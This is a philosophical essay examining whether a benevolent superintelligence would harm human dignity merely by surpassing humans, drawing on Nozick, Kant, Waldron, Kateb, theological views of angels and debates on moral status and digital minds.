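Robert Nozick thought that self-esteem almost always involves comparison. His example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball jump shots out of 150 tries. Everyone else in the village can sink only one. He and his neighbours think he is very good at it. Then Jerry West, one of the best professional players of the time, comes to the village.

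Nozick's next example is a mathematician who works hard, occasionally thinks up an interesting conjecture, and nicely proves a theorem. He then discovers a group of whizzes who quickly prove or disprove any conjecture he comes up with, and who think up very deep theorems of their own. Nozick says that both men will conclude that they weren't very good after all. The second story almost exactly describes what happened to complexity theorists more than fifty years later, in the autumn of 2026, except that Nozick's whizzes were people rather than AIs.

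The villager can still sink 15 shots out of 150. Nozick explains the change in the villager's self-esteem by saying there is no standard of doing something well apart from how others do it or could do it. He quotes Leon Trotsky's prediction that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx, and remarks that such a person wouldn't feel clever, because everyone else would be at that level too.

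Nozick overstates how much doing something well depends on comparison with others. A bridge that stays up is a success even if someone else could have built a more elegant one, and a correct proof remains correct when someone finds a shorter one. He admits an exception in a footnote, where he says it makes sense to want to be as wise or as enlightened as possible but finds it bizarre to want to be the most enlightened person alive. He suspects that the absolutely most important things don't lend themselves to comparison, then plays the exception down as being of limited sociological interest, "though of great personal" interest. The exception matters more for the dignity claim than for his argument about envy, because dignity is supposed to be among the most important things.

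### Goods that depend on what others have

The villager's reputation was a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in 1976. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better if everyone does it. A warm coat, by contrast, is just as warm when the neighbours have one. A competitive person, as Nozick defines the term, values a thing purely for position. Such a person would like to be the only one of two people who has it, but doesn't care whether both have it or neither does.

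People often describe positional losses in terms of dignity. In the blog post *Dignity*, Bryson (2026) reports a discussion in Berlin about nostalgia for Soviet times in Eastern Europe. The participants concluded that people there have a far better standard of living now but felt they had more dignity then, which essentially meant that they had felt less far behind their neighbours. *Social Bases of Self-Esteem* cites Adam Smith's example of a respectable eighteenth-century day-labourer, who would be ashamed to appear in public without a clean linen shirt.

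But the labourer wanted a linen shirt to keep up with other people, and a society can satisfy that wish for all its members at once. The status of most capable mind is a strictly positional good, because only one kind of being can hold it. A superintelligence would take that status from humans without making any human mind worse. People would also be no further behind one another than before, so they wouldn't suffer the loss that Bryson describes unless some got much more out of the machine than others.

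In an ordinary contest, the winner gains the rank that the loser gives up. But a superintelligence might not care about its rank, in which case humanity would lose its position without anyone else enjoying it. This slightly supports the dignity claim, because one can't dismiss the loss by pointing to a happy winner, but the claim still requires that the lost position was worth having.

### A mind that is better on every dimension

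Nozick doubted that a society could cure envy by making people equal in some respect, such as wealth, because they would start comparing themselves by looks, intelligence or athletic skill instead. He thought it more promising for people to disagree about which qualities matter and how much. Each person would then have a better chance of finding something that they do well and that some others admire. He warned against organising this disagreement centrally, because everyone would then compare themselves by their contribution to the effort.

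An example shows why the remedy works among people. Suppose Maria scores 9 out of 10 for music and 3 for chess, and Tom scores the reverse. Maria counts music four times as heavily as chess, so she gives herself 4 × 9 + 3 = 39 points and Tom 4 × 3 + 9 = 21. Tom counts chess four times as heavily as music, so he gives himself 39 and Maria 21. Each ranks above the other by standards they sincerely hold, and neither has made a mistake.

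A machine that scores 10 for both would get 50 points by Maria's weights and 50 by Tom's. No other positive weights would help them, because if the machine's score mᵢ is higher than a person's score xᵢ on every dimension i, then the weighted total Σwᵢmᵢ is higher than Σwᵢxᵢ for any positive weights wᵢ. Nozick's remedy relies on each person being better than others at something, so it can't give anyone a favourable comparison with a mind that is better at everything.

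A superintelligence is not quite such a mind, because its definition covers only intellectual work. People also admire courage, and it is doubtful that a machine with nothing to lose could show any. Some things that people value about themselves can't be scored, such as being a particular child's mother or somebody's friend of forty years. According to *The Fourth Humiliation*, the blog post that adds AI to Freud's list, people are desperate to find areas where AI hasn't yet caught up with humans. If they choose chess, then poetry, then scientific intuition, the next model may catch up each time. Being a particular child's mother is a safer thing to value, because no future model will have given birth to that child.

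Nozick also considered someone who scores lowest on every dimension that others think important. One could console this person by saying that they had realised more of their potential than most people do. Humanity could console itself in the same way, since human brains produced general relativity on about as much power as a dim light bulb uses. But as Nozick points out, this adds another dimension of comparison, and humans might not stay ahead on that one either.

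The remedy would still work between humans. Maria is 18 points ahead of Tom by her own weights, whatever the machine scores. The remedy would weaken only if people stopped caring about the skills that machines had taken over, as they largely have with mental arithmetic but not with chess. So it matters a great deal whether Maria also compares herself with the machine.

### Whether people belong in the same comparison as a machine

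In Nozick's model, people judge their scores against those of "other similar beings", their reference group. Whether a superintelligence would count as similar depends partly on psychology, and the experiments suggest that people compare themselves with a machine more readily when it works beside them at the same task. Nozick observed that people can ignore a distant person who has achieved more, but not someone they meet every day. Many people now have an AI on their phones, so it is harder to ignore than a distant basketball star such as Jerry West.

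Whether a comparison makes sense depends on its purpose. Boxing has weight classes, and a sensible flyweight doesn't feel diminished because a heavyweight could knock him out. A runner of seventy isn't making excuses when she compares her times with those of other seventy-year-olds. Someone choosing who should read an X-ray has good reason to compare the radiologist with the machine, since the patient wants the tumour found, but there is little reason to make that comparison when judging whether the radiologist has made good use of her talents.

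A defender of the dignity claim could object that this is all about individuals, while the claim is about humanity. Humanity as a whole has no other people to compare itself with, and a superintelligence might be the only thing similar enough to be its rival. But Nozick noticed that people don't get self-esteem from outranking animals. Nobody thinks, "I'm pretty good; I have an opposable thumb and can speak some language." Every human being has so far belonged to the most capable kind of mind on Earth, so belonging to it can't set anyone apart from other people.

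If Nozick is right, belonging to the cleverest species has done nothing for people's self-esteem in daily life, because everyone they compare themselves with belongs to it too, so losing that distinction would not lower their self-esteem. A machine could still hurt a person's self-esteem by doing that person's job better, but this could happen long before any machine surpassed humanity as a whole.

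## Human dignity as rank and as inherent worth

Dignity differs from self-esteem, since people attribute it to newborn babies, who have no opinion of themselves, and to prisoners who have lost their pride. So even if Nozick was right that nobody feels better for belonging to the cleverest species, human dignity might still depend on belonging to it. Some writers understand dignity as rank, a high position relative to other beings, while others understand it as inherent worth, which each person has without comparison to anyone else. A person's rank can fall because somebody else has risen, but it is harder to see how a superior mind could reduce a worth that involves no comparison.

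### Above the animals

The Romans used *dignitas* for the honour and deference that went with a high office or rank, and most Romans had little of it. The statesman Cicero often uses the word this way in *On Duties* (44 BC). He tells magistrates to uphold the dignity of the state, and advises men of rank that a fine house may enhance their dignity but can't wholly secure it.

In another passage of the same book, Cicero applies the word to human nature in general. He says that cattle care only for bodily pleasure, while the human mind feeds on learning and reflection, and that anyone who remembers the dignity of human nature will see how shameful it is to live for luxury. The comparison is meant to make people behave better. It doesn't require humans to be at the top, so a superintelligence wouldn't undermine it, because people would still differ from cattle as much as before. Cicero himself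 didn't think humans were at the top, and elsewhere he describes reason as something they share with the gods.

Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) praised humans for having no fixed place. In his account, only humans can choose what to become, while animals receive at birth everything they will ever have and the nature of the highest spirits was fixed at the creation or soon after. In the translation on Fordham University's website, God tells the first man that he may sink to the level of the beasts or, through intellect and judgement, rise to the divine. Pico thought the spirits beyond the world had reason to envy humans, although he considered those spirits higher.

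If a superintelligence could rewrite its own software, its nature would not be fixed like that of Pico's spirits. It would be freer to choose its nature than people are, since people, as Anders complained, still have the bodies of cave dwellers. Humans would no longer be the only creatures able to remake themselves, but they would be as free as before to make something of their lives. Dignity requires only this freedom in the account of the philosopher James Griffin, who revived Pico's idea in a 2008 book on human rights. He dropped most of the theology and based dignity on the capacity to choose and pursue one's own idea of a good life, and a person would have no less of that capacity if a machine had it too.

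### A nobility that includes everyone

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern human dignity is still a rank, but one that everybody now holds. He hypothesizes that societies have tried to give every person some of the respect they once reserved for the nobility. He draws on the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared modern society to a caste society with only one very high caste. Assaulting an ordinary person is then something like the sacrilege of striking a prince. For example, chivalry used to protect captured knights, while captors abused common soldiers and probably slaughtered them. The Geneva Conventions now forbid humiliating treatment of any prisoner.

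Waldron also points to an older ranking, the great chain of being, which rises from stones through plants, beasts, and humans to angels and God. In such rankings, everyone within a rank is equal, so people could be one another's equals while far superior minds existed above them.

If a British king created a title above duke, the dukes would walk further back in processions but keep their land. Vlastos similarly observes that first-class citizenship no longer distinguishes anyone once everybody has it, but its privileges are still worth having. Waldron treats a status as a set of rights, so a cleverer machine would not lower people's status merely by existing.

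Laws and customs could lower people's rank. A government that protected AI systems at people's expense, or let officials search ordinary homes because their occupants were only human, would bring back a second caste. Waldron warns that the present equality is fragile, citing the treatment of detainees in the War on Terror. He also notes that some noble privileges shrink when everyone shares them. A nobleman's right to be consulted on great affairs of state becomes one vote among tens of millions, which some citizens complain is meaningless. Officials who could consult a superintelligence might pay even less attention to voters, who would then lose influence but keep their legal rank.

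Waldron prefers to start his account of dignity from law rather than moral philosophy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' article on *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* warns against conceding too quickly that a legal account of dignity can do without moral theory. This matters because legislators can abolish a rank that other legislators created. Anyone who thought legislators had no right to abolish the rank of human beings would need a reason why human beings deserve it.

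### George Kateb and the highest species

In *Human Dignity* (2011), the Princeton political theorist George Kateb divides dignity into the equal status of individuals in relation to one another and the superior stature of the human species over every other species. He defends both without appealing to religion. He argues that language lets humans build a second world besides the natural one, which makes them free, creative and unpredictable in a way no other species is. He concludes that humanity is only partly natural and is therefore the highest species.

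Kateb also gives humanity the task of stewarding nature. This includes preserving nature on Earth and learning the truth about the universe, admiring it and wondering at it. Nature cannot do this for itself, and in his view a universe that no mind knew about might as well not exist.

A superintelligence would threaten Kateb's idea of stature more than any of these other accounts of dignity. Cicero's account requires humans to be above cattle, and Waldron's requires them to share a high rank, but Kateb's requires them to be the highest. He seems to have seen the risk. Doomen (2012), in *Book review of Human Dignity, George Kateb*, quotes him as calling humanity "the highest species on earth—so far". His argument for stewardship also assumes, for the time being, that there are no other minds in the universe, or none that humans could ever reach. A superintelligence would be another mind on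 the same planet, one that people could talk to. It would know more about nature than humans do and would probably take better care of it, given the damage to the planet that Kateb himself laments. Humans would remain indispensable only if the machine could not admire or wonder at anything.

Kateb wrote that the ability to use language was unique to humans and the key to their uniqueness. About a decade later, well before any superintelligence, machines challenged this part of his case by writing fluent prose. He could reply that their fluency is still a human product because language models learned from human writing. But children also learn to speak from other people, and the poems they write are still considered their own.

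Kateb's claim that humans are the highest species could remain literally true after AI surpassed them, since a computer isn't a species, but this would preserve little beyond his wording. He also regards great achievements as evidence of human stature, and a superintelligence might be the greatest achievement of all. If so, humans would lose their stature by creating the best evidence for it. They could still be proud of having built the machine, but they could no longer claim to rank highest.

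Whether this would affect individuals depends on how Kateb connects the two parts of dignity. Debes (2011), in a review of *Human Dignity*, quotes Kateb's statement that every member of the species deserves treatment "consonant with the high worth of the species". Doomen thinks that the dignity of people who can't claim any merit of their own depends mostly on the species' stature. If the worth of the species fell, the case for treating a severely disabled person well might weaken too. But Kateb writes of high worth, not the highest. Human music, law and science would be as good after the machine's arrival as before, and people would still be equal to one another.

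Debes thinks Kateb should have tried to show only that humans are distinctive, not that they are superior. That position would be safer, since people would still differ in many ways from a superintelligence. But Doomen objects that being unique doesn't elevate a species. Few people would rank the platypus above the otter just because it is unique.

People who believe that being surpassed by AI harms human dignity could find Kateb useful because he calls dignity an existential value rather than a moral one. He means that it concerns properly recognising what people are, not preventing suffering. Humanity could therefore lose stature even if everyone stayed healthy and cheerful. But proper recognition has to be accurate, and once a superintelligence existed, it would be accurate to describe humans as the second most capable kind of mind. Kateb explains what humanity would lose, but not why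 the loss would injure anyone.

### Worth without a price

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of dignity as inherent worth. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a lost umbrella can be replaced by a new one. Something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Anders's dying patient in California regretted that there were no spare men, but for Kant, having no equivalent is what sets a person above replaceable things.

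Germany's Constitutional Court applied an idea of this kind in 2006, in a case that Waldron discusses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a German law allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court struck down the law because killing the passengers would violate their dignity, even if they had only minutes to live. Waldron calls the decision admirable and brave, but he thinks "worth" would be a better name for what the court protected, and closer to Kant's word, *Würde*. If a few doomed passengers cannot be weighed against a crowd on the ground, it is hard to see how a person's worth could be reduced by comparison with a cleverer mind.

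Kant based dignity on the capacity for morality and, as Doomen notes, allowed that any rational being may have it, not only humans. In a 1755 book on astronomy, he had already speculated about the inhabitants of other planets and imagined that some were superior to humans and would marvel at Isaac Newton as people marvel at an ape. His later theory allows such beings to have dignity, and a superintelligence too if it could act on moral principles, without humans losing theirs.

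In 1788 Kant quoted Fontenelle's remark that he bowed to a great man but his spirit did not. Kant added that his own spirit bowed to a humble person whose character was more upright than his. Brilliance alone would not have had that effect on him, but a superintelligence might also be morally better than people, and that would be harder to accept. Kant said that the example of a more upright person strikes down one's self-conceit. It does not remove one's dignity, because someone who often fails to do their duty still has the capacity to do it.

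Some critics think dignity is a confused concept. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it useless in a 2003 editorial, arguing that "autonomy" could replace it without loss. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2008 that people say slavery takes away a person's dignity and also that nothing can. Waldron answers this kind of objection by comparing dignity to freedom. In a slave society, a person can be legally free even while somebody wrongly keeps them in chains. In the same way, he argues, "dignity" can refer both to a status that people have and to the demand that others respect it. He also suspects that both critics were mainly annoyed with Catholics who invoked dignity against stem-cell research. Macklin might still be right whatever her motive, and her proposal is a good test of the dignity claim. With "autonomy" in place of "dignity", the claim becomes that a superior mind would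 leave people less able to run their own lives, which a benevolent one need not do. Anyone who thinks dignity would be harmed even then has to explain what it includes besides autonomy.

### Living below God and the angels

For thousands of years, most religious people have believed in minds far better than their own, and many of them have also believed in human dignity. The Catholic Herald (2025) cites the biblical description of man as "a little lower than the angels" in an article on the Vatican's declaration *Dignitas Infinita*. According to the declaration, people can lose their moral dignity by sinning, but nothing can take away the dignity they have simply by existing.

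The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that humans are made in God's image even though angels surpass them in the quality that matters most to that likeness. In *Whether the angels are more to the image of God than man*, reproduced by CCEL, he says that a creature is in God's image chiefly because of its intellect, and that angels are more in God's image than humans because their intellect is more perfect. He allows that humans resemble God more in some lesser respects. For example, humans come from humans, as God comes from God in the doctrine of the Trinity.

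The philosopher Bonnie Kent finds little Christian support for the equal dignity of all humans from the time of the Church Fathers to the end of the Middle Ages. Theologians were much more interested in whether all rational creatures, including angels, had equal dignity. Aquinas thought that angels had more dignity in the order of nature because they were better at thinking and choosing. Peter Olivi and Duns Scotus avoided this conclusion only by denying that angels had better minds. They argued that humans must have the same kind of rational powers as angels, because Christ had promised his followers that they would be equal to the angels in heaven.

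A superintelligence also differs from an angel in ways that might matter. Believers never thought that humans had once ranked highest and were then surpassed by angels. Angels also don't compete with people in daily life, so a mathematician who believed in them could still hope to be the first to prove a theorem. Most importantly, in the religious tradition God made humans and loves them, so they owe their worth to the superior being. People would have made the superintelligence themselves, and someone who gladly accepts ranking below God may resent ranking below something humans created.

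For believers, a superintelligence would not affect this source of worth, because it would not change what God thinks of people. The religious tradition gives nonbelievers less reassurance, but it does show that "dignity" does not require being the highest. A psalm describes humans as both lower than the angels and crowned with glory, and generations of readers have seen no contradiction in it.

### Whether a better mind would have higher moral status

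A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Many people would kill one mouse to save five mice but would not kill one person to save five people. If people have this protection against being sacrificed because their minds are more developed than those of mice, a mind far more developed than theirs might have even stronger protection. It might then be permissible to sacrifice people for its sake, which would be much worse for them than a loss of prestige.

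The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected this possibility in a 2009 article about enhanced humans. He argued that moral status has a threshold: a being that can respond to reasons and answer for its actions is a person, and further improvement doesn't make it more of a person. Similarly, a racing driver has no more right to use the road than anyone else with a driving licence. Commonweal's reviewer of Kateb asks whether, if dignity rests on the capacity for self-reflective thought and agency, people who excel in that capacity have more dignity. A threshold would answer this objection, because everyone who meets it would have equal dignity.

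Jeff McMahan, writing in the same year, was less sure that persons were the highest category. If differences in mental capacity can put persons above animals, it is hard to rule out that equally large differences would put some other being above persons. In 2013 Nicholas Agar developed this idea into an inductive argument. A rock has no moral status, a creature that can feel has some and a person has more, so there may well be a further step. People might be unable to describe that step, just as a mouse cannot understand accountability. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create beings with this higher status, which he called "post-persons", because it might then become permissible to sacrifice ordinary people, and nobody is obliged to create beings with such great moral needs.

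Thomas Douglas, also in 2013, agreed that Buchanan's reply fails, but he didn't accept that this settles the case against enhancement. Beings with higher status might leave ordinary people less protected from permissible harm, but the new beings would be very well protected. The overall distribution of protection therefore need not be worse, though this is unlikely to satisfy the people who lost protection.

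Agar's series is short, and his point about the limits of human understanding also counts against him. He can't show that a post-person would deserve greater protection if nobody can say what would raise it above a person. Buchanan's side has to explain why the last threshold is one that the philosophers discussing it have already crossed. The best explanation is that persons, unlike mice, can object to how others treat them and give reasons. A person could still tell a superintelligence, "You have no right to do this to me," even if the machine was better at arguing. This makes the threshold view reasonable, but doesn't prove that there is no higher threshold.

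A benevolent superintelligence might have higher status than humans and still never sacrifice anyone. People would then be safe because the superintelligence was kind, and no longer because sacrificing them would be wrong. If Agar is right, human dignity could fall in this way even though nobody was treated badly.

### Beings with more to gain

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a related problem in a 2021 paper on digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. They distinguished minds with higher moral status from "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being from the same resources than people do. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A digital mind might have more intense experiences than any animal, have many more of them per hour because its hardware is faster, or grow by acquiring more hardware.

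Suppose a unit of electricity gives a person 1 unit of well-being and a digital mind 1,000. Someone who wanted to produce as much well-being as possible would give all the electricity to the digital mind. This would count each unit of well-being equally, whoever enjoys it, so it wouldn't treat the person as a lesser being. Similarly, doctors who treat a heart attack before a sprained wrist don't think the patient with the sprain matters less. But they eventually treat the sprain, while the person in the example might never get any electricity.

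Shulman and Bostrom suggested a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive the remaining 0.01 per cent. This would achieve nearly all the possible well-being. Humans could also be very comfortable if digital minds had made the economy enormously larger. Owning only a tiny fraction of the world would not reduce their worth.

A superintelligence might not be a super-beneficiary. Elamrani (2025) concludes in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* that current attempts to build conscious machines have most likely not produced anything conscious in the human sense, though some theories leave room for it. A machine could be better than people at all intellectual work and feel nothing, and it would then probably have no well-being to increase. Kant based dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles, not on feelings, so on his account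 such a machine might still have dignity if it had that capacity.

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate of the probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent. Assuming that developers created the first one by 2040, the experts also estimated what share of all digital well-being ten years later would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for well-being. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, raising the mean to 23.1 per cent.

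The doubters thought that such minds would be too hard to build so soon and that companies would have little reason to pay for them. Some suspected that greater intelligence brings finer distinctions between experiences rather than proportionally more happiness or suffering. Others wondered whether "1,000 times" means anything when comparing such different minds. But some experts suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. The survey probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously, which makes the low median more striking. But it covered only the first ten years and had no question about whether such minds would have higher moral status.

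### What each view implies

The accounts give different answers about a superintelligence that treats everybody well.

| If human dignity is … | Would a superior mind lower it just by existing? | What else could lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| superiority to the animals | No | People choosing to live like animals |
| a noble rank that everyone holds | No | Laws or customs that put people in a lower caste |
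| the unmatched stature of the species | Yes | Any other being that overtook humans |
| the inherent worth of a rational being | No | Nothing, though others can fail to respect it |
| a moral status that depends on mental capacity | Only if there is a status above that of persons | A great loss of mental capacity, on some versions |

A status above that of persons would matter seriously to everyone below it, but such a status may not exist. If AI surpassed humans, however, they would certainly lose stature, because Kateb defines stature as superiority. Anyone who bases the dignity claim on stature therefore has to explain why losing it would leave people worse off even if they kept their rights, abilities and equality with one another.

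## The argument that permanently losing the status of most capable mind is a harm

Writers who say that people would be worse off merely for losing first place rarely set out their reasoning in steps. A defender of the dignity claim could put it like this:

1. Humans are now the most capable minds on Earth.
2. A superintelligence would end this status permanently.
3. The status is part of human dignity, or people cannot keep their dignity without it.
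4. Losing it is a harm, even if the superintelligence serves every other human interest.

The four premises imply that building a superintelligence would harm people, even if it treated them well. The harm might still be worth accepting. Someone could accept all four premises and still want the superintelligence built, just as a patient can regard a scar as a real harm and still be glad of the operation.

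### Who defends which part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer now best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, discussed benevolent superintelligence in his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*. The essay concerns the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels whose people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and lack nothing, while superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children are supposed to be the heroes but Aslan, a godlike lion, defeats the witch and the children are "just along for the ride". He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth, technology and freedom without any Minds to "usurp the role of main character", and he plainly would prefer that himself.

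Yudkowsky objects to superior persons living alongside people who never got to choose their own future, and he calls what those people would lose their destiny, not their dignity. He isn't troubled by rank as such. He believes that the universe already contains vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his own, and writes that "any shrivelable souls can already go ahead and shrivel". He wants people to grow into Minds over time. Until then, he recommends building a superintelligence that is not a person and has no experiences, if that is possible. Such a machine would outthink everybody, so he can't be objecting to that.

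Roman Yampolskiy (2018) writes in *Human Indignity* that if AIs became more intelligent than people, the indignity would come from "being relegated to an inferior place in the world". He goes straight on to unemployment, poverty, lost rights and possible extermination, so he does not have a benevolent machine in mind. His main subject is a legal loophole in which someone forms a company, puts a program in charge of it and withdraws, which may leave the program with the company's legal rights. He says that giving human rights to a cockroach would be the ultimate assault on human dignity, which shows that the indignity he objects to does not depend on being surpassed in intelligence.

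The summary of an essay by the philosopher and neuroscientist Nayef Al-Rodhan, in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* (2026), warns that humans may become the first species "to engineer the end of its own primacy". Al-Rodhan grants that superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, but he still calls the erosion of dignity a profound risk. However, he grounds dignity in many things, including security, human rights, justice and opportunity, and a benevolent superintelligence could protect most of them. He comes closest to claiming that losing primacy is itself a harm when he worries that moral reasoning will lose its place once people treat human judgement as inferior to a machine's.

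In May 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which they asked, "What is there left for our species to do?" (quoted in Rainie, 2025, *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human*). Their editor, Bari Weiss, described the subject as the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced, but also promised an age of flourishing (*Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, 2025). Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025) reprints a passage in which Balwit says she used to write 2,000 words an hour and that this skill is now obsolete. She feels humbled by how easily Claude does "what used to make me feel uniquely valuable", and she finds it eerie that she sometimes takes a hard question to Claude instead of to her brilliant partner. People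 may recover from an identity crisis of this kind, and Cowen and Balwit welcome the technology that causes it.

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, goes further than any of them. In Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (2026), he attacks governments that cheer "the end of humans' status as the most creative, productive beings". He rejects even the best case, in which superintelligence does the work and everyone receives an income, as an affront to "our dignity as a species whose telos [purpose] is to produce and achieve". But his reason is that people exist to achieve things, which doesn't require them to achieve more than anyone else.

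### Whether humans hold a title that a machine could take

Whether humans are the most capable minds depends on what counts as capable. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, argues that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, because animals have useful mental abilities that humans lack. A bat, for example, can catch a moth in the dark by listening for echoes. Humans rank above bats only if reasoning, language and planning count for more than echolocation, which is a judgment humans made.

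This is a fair point about bats, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which would surpass people at reasoning, language and planning, the abilities they chose to count. Conti thinks humans have already lost part of their status as the most capable minds, since they are no longer the only beings on Earth with a command of language.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a more serious objection in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). She argues that "superhuman" in this debate refers only to how well a system performs tasks. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, how a faster problem-solver with no empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could be more than human. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning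 people. In her view, Superman is superhuman because he has everything people have and more of it, including love, grief and doubt, whereas an AI is "dark inside".

AI has improved enormously since Vallor wrote this, but it has improved at tasks, which does not refute her point. A defender of the argument could reply that the status concerns only intellectual work, and that humans will lose it whether or not machines feel anything. That is true, but it makes the link with dignity harder to believe. If "capable" covers everything a human mind does, including remorse and affection, dignity might well have something to do with it, but then a machine that felt nothing would not take the status from humans. The argument equivocates if it uses the narrow meaning to show that humans will lose the status and the broad one to show that the loss matters.

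Vallor's objection works only against machines without experiences. Bengio also asked her why a silicon machine could not perform any computation a brain can. She thinks computational theories of the mind are mistaken or incomplete, but she accepts that brains might conceivably work by some kind of biological computation. If feelings come with the right computations, a superintelligence could surpass people at grief and love too.

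Yudkowsky would first build a superintelligence that feels nothing, the kind of machine Vallor refuses to call superhuman. They disagree about a great deal, but on either view people could live alongside such a machine and still be the fullest minds on the planet. One answer to the dignity claim would therefore be to ensure that the machine feels nothing. Yudkowsky admitted he was somewhat confused about how to do that, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has feelings.

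### What permanence adds

If AI became more capable than people, humanity could not expect to regain its status as the most capable mind, because AI could go on improving while people's brains stayed much as they are. A boxer who loses his title, by contrast, can ask for a rematch or, if he is too old, train a younger boxer to win it back.

Permanence can multiply an existing harm, but it cannot make a harmless defeat harmful. If being second harms people by an amount *h* each year, then *T* years of it harm them by *h* × *T*, and if *h* is zero, the total is zero however long it lasts. Someone who thinks that one year in second place would do people no harm, but that permanent second place would, has to explain what is different about the hundredth year.

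Permanence matters because it takes away prospects, which are separate from rank. A student barred from every library for life loses the chance to become a scholar, which a week's ban would not take away. Similarly, if a machine overtook humanity for only twenty years, people could spend those years trying to catch up, and might look back on them as the most exciting in history. They would have no such project if they could never catch up, and that is a loss for those who would have wanted to take part. A person with no interest in the contest would hardly notice it.

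The loss might not be permanent either. Yudkowsky thinks people should become more intelligent at whatever pace makes for a good life, until they are Minds too. One reader replied that among six billion people, somebody would want to do this as fast as possible and would then make everyone else's efforts as superfluous as the machine had. Suppose a woman in Lagos enhanced her brain until she could outthink every computer. The most capable mind would be human again, but almost everyone else would still be less capable than the machines. Anyone who takes no comfort from her success must care about something other than the species' rank, probably how far ordinary people have fallen behind.

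People could also regain their status as the most capable minds by switching the machine off, if they still had the power. Yudkowsky calls creating a new kind of sentient mind "a huge and non-undoable act", presumably because undoing it would mean killing a person. Shutting down a machine that has no experiences would not raise this problem. People might never want to shut it down if hospitals and farms had come to depend on it, but then they would be keeping it because they preferred its help to their old status.

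### A feeling, a rank or a part in the story

The premise that ties the status to dignity can mean at least three things, and they are not equally plausible.

The claim may mean that people cannot keep their sense of dignity when a machine outdoes them. Balwit's remark about being humbled supports this, and so does an experience Conti describes in Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement* (2026). He gave Claude some sources for an article he meant to write, and within minutes it came close to the argument he was planning. He found this "phenomenally deflating" and asked himself what he still had to offer.

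If being surpassed were harmful only because it feels bad, changing the feeling would remove the harm completely. Yudkowsky suggests that people could create minds whose emotional makeup keeps them from feeling overshadowed by superior minds. One of his readers proposes creating large numbers of digital people who care little about status, so that everyone now alive could be a hero to somebody. Many people will feel that there is something wrong with creating people to serve as admirers, even if the admiration is sincere. If so, they think more is at stake than how it feels to be surpassed.

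On another reading, being the most capable mind is itself part of human dignity, as Kateb's idea of stature implies. But suppose marine biologists discovered a gentle creature in the deep ocean that was far cleverer than any human and had lived there for a million years. Humans would never have been the most capable minds on Earth. It would be odd to conclude that nobody in history had full human dignity. It would be even odder to say that everyone had it until the discovery, since dignity would then depend on not knowing about the creature. A defender could consistently answer that dignity has several parts and that people had always lacked this one without knowing it, but a part that nobody in history missed can't be very important.

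In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) describes a related danger, the erosion of human exceptionalism. He writes that if intelligence stops being uniquely human, moral and legal orders based on that uniqueness will need to be reinterpreted. That may take lawyers a lot of work, but a court that had based people's rights on their unique intelligence could base them on their capacity to suffer instead, and people would be no worse off.

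The most persuasive reading concerns people's part in making history. This is what Yudkowsky means by "main characters", and it is Conti's main theme. Conti expects "more science but fewer, or no, scientists", and thinks people have always wanted poets as well as poems. He is especially worried about vocations. He argues that a surgeon finds purpose in her work because she believes she is healing the sick, and that she couldn't find it by operating just to have a purpose. Once she knows that a machine would do better, she can no longer believe that her work matters. He thinks people would be left with only hobbies.

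A superintelligence could try to leave people something to do. Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's Minds give people whatever they ask for instead of sometimes telling them to work it out for themselves. But he doubts that a role given to people in this way would satisfy them. The people of the Culture send missions to help less fortunate civilisations, which he dismisses as "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". He says the Minds manage perfectly well without humans, but "the humans need to be needed".

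His readers argued about whether people would be needed. One cited the economic principle that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a person can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person should make widgets. Another reader replied that this works only as long as nobody can use the person's share of resources to run a second Mind. Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a person can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. A benevolent superintelligence would not remove people to make room for more machines, so they could go on making widgets, but making one widget in 501 would give a person only a small part in history.

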